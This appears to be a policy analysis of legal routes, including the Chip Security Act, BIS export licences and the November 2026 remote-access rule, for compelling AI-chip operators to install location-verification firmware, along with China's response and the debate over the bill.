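Cheaper alternatives are poorly suited to these sites. A live video inspection needs an outside connection and would show the inside of a classified building on camera. Another proposal is for BIS to pick chips at random and have the owner ship them to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This needs no network, and data centres already replace faulty GPUs, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs cited by Avellar and Grunewald. But secure sites may not let hardware leave, and two days is enough time for the owner to install governance firmware on a chip before shipping it.

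Audits also have an exposure time, since an operator who rolls back the firmware the day after an annual inspection may go unnoticed for a year. More frequent visits would need more inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald doubt BIS would have enough resources even with the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027, and no system yet exists for accrediting private auditors.

Inspectors also can visit only the sites they know about. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where inspectors concentrated on known nuclear facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to find many of the military and other sensitive AI facilities that states do not declare. A smuggler's data centre with a few hundred GPUs and no outside connection would be much harder to find.

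## Whether governments can compel an update

Vendors can pressure an operator to install an update, but only a government can make refusal illegal. US law does not appear to require any operator to install governance firmware today. The nearest proposal is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that Congress may pass before the end of 2026. It would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not been diverted to a barred country. Companies could comply through physical audits, without new firmware, and the bill would probably not apply to most chips already in data centres.

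### The bill's progress

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version of the NDAA included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had not endorsed the Chip Security Act.

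On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the bill needed to go into the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the bill had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

The most detailed recent wording is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June and offered by Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan and one of the bill's sponsors. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), but it is unclear whether that bill included his amendment. The final law may differ.

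### What the June amendment requires

Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism would need to provide a reliable way to verify whether the chip has been illegally diverted.

The amendment covers AI accelerators for data centres, such as the H100, and the servers that contain them. It identifies them by export-control classification and adds any functionally equivalent product. It excludes ordinary processors, network switch chips and anything its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres.

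A mechanism can take any of these forms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary, or another company the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for every chip;
- location verification through signals to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- another method, or a combination, that the Secretary finds convincing enough.

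Only location verification requires code on the server, and even that could be host software. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could require location firmware where smuggling is common and accept audits elsewhere. It could also accept audits everywhere, and then no operator would have to update anything.

Another clause makes firmware more likely if Commerce does choose location verification. Under that clause, the amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a location check that needs physical hardware changes, so software and firmware are the obvious options.

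The deadlines are long for chips that are already ageing. The dates below assume, for illustration, that the Act becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the amendment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
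| Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Last date to require mechanisms from that study | 2 years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

An H100 sold in autumn 2023 would be over four years old when the first rule arrived and over seven at the last date in the table. Any stronger mechanism would also apply only "at the time the product is exported", re-exported or transferred. A chip exported in 2028 with a weak location check would therefore not have to receive a better one in 2031 unless it changed hands or crossed a border.

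### Chips that stay where they are

Whether the amendment reaches installed chips depends on three terms borrowed from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, an export sends an item out of the United States, a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end use or end user within one foreign country. A chip can therefore undergo an in-country transfer while it stays installed.

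| H100 | Would it need a mechanism under the final rule? |
|---|---|
| In a US data centre | No, because the amendment does not apply to chips in the United States |
| In Malaysia since 2024, with the same user and the same use | Probably not |
| The same chip, sold to another Malaysian company in 2028 | Yes, as an in-country transfer |
| The same chip, moved to Thailand in 2028 | Yes, as a re-export |
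| A chip newly exported to Malaysia in 2028 | Yes |

The second row is uncertain because that chip was exported in 2024. The amendment requires a mechanism for a chip that "is exported", but lets Commerce check the ownership and location of one that "has been exported". The different tenses suggest that the drafters meant the mechanism requirement to apply to future movements and the power to check to cover older chips as well. Commerce could therefore probably record the stationary chip and ask where it is, but would need another legal basis to make the operator install anything.

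The transfer rule could still gradually extend the requirement to some old chips. A cloud company that wanted to sell its H100s to another foreign company would first have to ensure that the chips had an approved mechanism. If Commerce required location firmware in that country, the seller or buyer would have to flash the GPU trays as part of the sale. An operator that kept its chips until they were worthless would never face this requirement.

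### Who would be responsible

Huizenga's amendment does not specify who must secure the chip. Commerce would have to invite comments on which "categories of persons" the duty covers and decide in its rule. The amendment exempts companies that only manufacture chips to someone else's design, but not NVIDIA, which designs its own. The duty could also fall on exporters, server makers or overseas buyers.

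Breaking Commerce's rule would violate the 2018 export law, which allows criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, which would be $60 million for 1,000 GPUs at $30,000 each. An operator would risk these penalties if the rule named operators, or if the operator itself re-exported or transferred chips without a mechanism. If the rule applied only to exporters, an operator who refused an update would mainly create a problem for its supplier.

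Under the June text, Commerce's rule "may include", but need not, a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a barred destination. The report would also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism.

Refusing an update is not on the list of things to report. However, if a chip relied on a location check that its operator never installed, the check could not confirm anything, and such a rule would require a report of the failure. Rolling back an update would look worse, since removing a working location check is fairly clearly an effort to disable it. Delay would be the hardest to treat as a violation, because the rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, and honest operators can take months to install an update.

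The amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, sale, physical security or export. The record would give auditors the list of chips they need, but the amendment does not require it to include each chip's firmware version.

### The clause on kill switches

Under the amendment's rules of interpretation, nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The amendment's examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which restricts a chip to certain places.

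The bill's clause on kill switches prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require one, but does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one under another law. A separate clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of an earlier version of the bill with similar wording, goes further than the text when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

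Offline licensing and update lifetimes stop a chip from computing, so Commerce could not cite this Act as an instruction to impose either. It could cite the Act for a location check that only reports its result. But such a check cannot make an operator keep its firmware current, because the chip works just as well without the check. To enforce updates, someone would have to notice the missing reports and punish whoever was responsible.

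### How the wording changed

The bill has gradually given companies and Commerce more flexibility. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines and assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, quotes the March 2026 committee text, which required verification "to the maximum extent practicable".

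The June amendment replaced that phrase with a requirement that verification be consistent with the recommendations Commerce sends to Congress. If Commerce recommended only audits and company statements, its final rule would not have to require more.

The reporting duty also changed. According to the Action Fund, the 2025 version required companies to notify the authorities if they obtained credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the June text, a failed check alone could trigger a report, but Commerce can decide not to require any reports.

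Huizenga's text also lets the Secretary waive the requirements if the Secretary finds that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Congress must receive 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver gives chip companies a second chance to avoid the rule if they fail to persuade Congress.

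Eastland describes the December version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the option to comply without firmware seems to have survived.

### Licences for new exports

BIS could act sooner by making governance firmware a condition of export licences. It could require the exporter to load the firmware and raise the anti-rollback ratchet before shipping, so no one would have to persuade the operator to install it.

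A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives BIS many more chances to set such conditions. It requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS judges each application individually.

Shipments to users with US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt from the licence requirement, but the exporter has to report them to BIS every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports include the product, quantity, destination and users, but not the firmware. If a US cloud company expands its data centre in Malaysia under this exemption, BIS issues no licence for the shipment, so it can't attach a firmware condition to one.

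If a licence condition is broken, BIS can most easily punish the exporter that holds the licence. The overseas buyer may also be liable if it accepted the condition and then removed the firmware. But if the buyer has no assets in the United States, BIS would find it much harder to collect a fine than to refuse the buyer's next shipment.

BIS could also make an export of new chips conditional on the buyer updating its old ones. The licence would then cover H100s that are not part of the shipment. This condition resembles Petrie's proposal to withhold favourable treatment on future purchases, and likewise works only on operators who want more chips.

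### A licence for chips already installed

The November rule also created a licensing duty that can fall directly on operators of installed chips. A company needs a licence if it uses a data centre to provide large amounts of computing power to customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The duty can apply to chips that arrived legally years ago. If a data centre starts offering such services later, the owner, operator or another party to the change has to get authorisation, according to National Law Review.

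The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that BIS uses to compare chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s. An operator with 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold by making about 7.5% of its fleet available to Chinese companies.

Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future exports to them.

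BIS does not appear to require governance firmware for these licences, but it could. For example, it could let a Malaysian operator keep its Chinese customers only if its GPUs report how those customers use them. This is probably the strongest existing legal means of getting an update onto chips that stay where they are, because the operator itself needs permission and would lose revenue without it.

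However, an operator could avoid the condition by dropping those customers. The control also does not affect a company that uses its chips only for itself and has no Chinese owner or customers.

The rule also requires suppliers to warn recipients about the licence requirement and ask whether a data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a recipient's refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign. BIS could extend this to firmware by telling exporters to treat a refusal to install location verification as a warning sign too. An operator that refused would not have broken any law, but its suppliers would have to resolve their doubts before selling it anything more.

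### Rules for operators at home

The most direct method would be a domestic law against running an accelerator without approved firmware. The government could then fine an operator that broke the law, or close its data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide and harder to move, so a lawful operator would have little choice but to comply.

The Chip Security Act would not compel updates in the United States, because the June amendment rules out any requirement on chips inside the country. American data centres hold many of the accelerators that would need a retrofit, and Congress would have to pass a separate law to cover them.

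Other governments could regulate the operators on their own territory. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. A disclosure rule is much milder than compulsory firmware, but Malaysia could enforce either against a local company far more easily than BIS could. The United States can also put pressure on the host government. Under the November rule, Commerce may use import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

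The routes differ mainly in whom they punish:

| Route | Chips it could reach | Who can be punished for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June text | Chips that go abroad, cross a foreign border or change user or use abroad | Whoever Commerce's rule names |
| Condition on an export licence | The chips in the shipment, and perhaps the buyer's older ones | The exporter, and possibly the buyer |
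| November rule on remote access | Installed chips abroad that serve restricted customers on a large scale | The operator or owner, if it continues without a licence |
| Condition on future purchases | Older chips of a returning customer | Nobody, though the operator may lose supply |
| Domestic law on operators | Every chip in the country | The operator |

NVIDIA's new requirement that non-US neoclouds run its location software is a private version of the fourth route. NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

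### When the vendor may not supply the update

US export law may forbid NVIDIA from supplying governance firmware for diverted chips. General Prohibition Ten of the export regulations bars people from selling, moving, using or otherwise servicing an item when they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. This is presumably one reason NVIDIA cannot repair restricted chips in China.

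The prohibition does not mention firmware, but helping the holder of a smuggled H100 install a new release would look very much like servicing the chip if an NVIDIA engineer did it. Publishing the file for all customers is different because NVIDIA would not know which chips were running it. However, the regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable.

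This creates a problem for location verification. Suppose a smuggled chip somehow receives the first governance release and reports to NVIDIA from Shanghai. If the release later needs a security fix, NVIDIA may not be able to supply the fix to that chip without breaking the law, and the holder can keep using the flawed version.

The November rule could cause a similar problem at data centres that rent computing power to restricted customers. It covers associated software and technology as well as chips. If the GPU firmware counts as associated software, a vendor that knows a data centre is providing unlicensed services may need a licence to send it an update.

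BIS can solve this problem itself. The regulations let a person who knows of a violation notify BIS and ask permission to deal with the item anyway. BIS could grant NVIDIA a standing permission limited to governance firmware, on condition that the release did not also fix bugs or improve performance. This would be awkward because firmware is bundled, so NVIDIA would need to produce a separate package for chips it is trying not to support.

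### China's response

China has treated the American proposals as a security threat. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for compulsory location tracking and claimed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

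NVIDIA replied within a week in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* The company denied that its GPUs contained any of these and argued that they should not, because an attacker could find and use any hidden control. It compared proposals for such controls to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s that gave the US government a way to read private communications.

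NVIDIA did not rule out all monitoring. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence fits that description, at least where customers are free to remove it, but a compulsory licence check would not.

In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. This guidance covered buying and installing chips, not updating them.

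China could also forbid operators to install American governance firmware. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 already bars organisations from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and officials might argue that a US location check is such a measure. An operator with data centres in both China and Malaysia could then break US rules by refusing the firmware or Chinese rules by installing it. The June amendment would address a small part of this conflict by requiring Commerce to explain how its rule applies in countries whose laws restrict data transfers.

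### The argument over the Chip Security Act

Supporters mainly argue that current enforcement misses too much. In a letter of 20 March 2026 to the Commerce Secretary, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026) lists recent smuggling cases, including an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported over $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware. The letter also quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who said he was concerned that the smuggling his agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg".

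Cotton and Huizenga, who sent the letter together, accept that "no tool is foolproof". They expect better checks to help US companies sell more chips, because officials could approve exports they now consider too risky. They also asked Commerce to start requiring technical measures against diversion before the Act passed, so they evidently think Commerce already has that power.

The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. If that is roughly right, even a check that many smugglers evaded could be worthwhile. But the chips in that estimate are already in China, and the Act would not put a location check on them.

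The industry's most prominent objection concerns feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, disputes this. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

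The Action Fund adds that prototypes already run on the H100 and that NVIDIA has described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad further weakens the objection to a basic location check. But it does not show that the check would work against an operator trying to deceive it, as an anti-smuggling system must.

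Trade associations have also asked that companies validate the technology at "global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22 because the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. A fair test could start with new chip shipments to a few high-risk countries, and the June text would allow Commerce to do that.

Other opponents worry about sales. A former congressman who voted for strict satellite export controls in 1998 argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that those controls led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts and advertise them as free of US restrictions. He fears that buyers of AI chips will do the same, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

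The satellite case is a reasonable warning about customers in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, who can choose between suppliers. The Huawei figure is weaker evidence against this bill, because it covers sales inside China, where US controls already keep out NVIDIA's best chips. The Action Fund argues that the bill would help exports, because without a way to track chips, the government has to block sales to whole regions. Neither side offers evidence of how many customers would switch suppliers because of a location check alone.

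The Action Fund responds to fears about backdoors by saying that location software would be transparent, would not affect the chip's work, and would be "controlled by the chip's owner". These are good reasons for an honest company to accept the software, but an owner who controls it can also decline to install it or can remove it later. To prevent that, Commerce would have to require something closer to what NVIDIA and the Chinese government both say they oppose.
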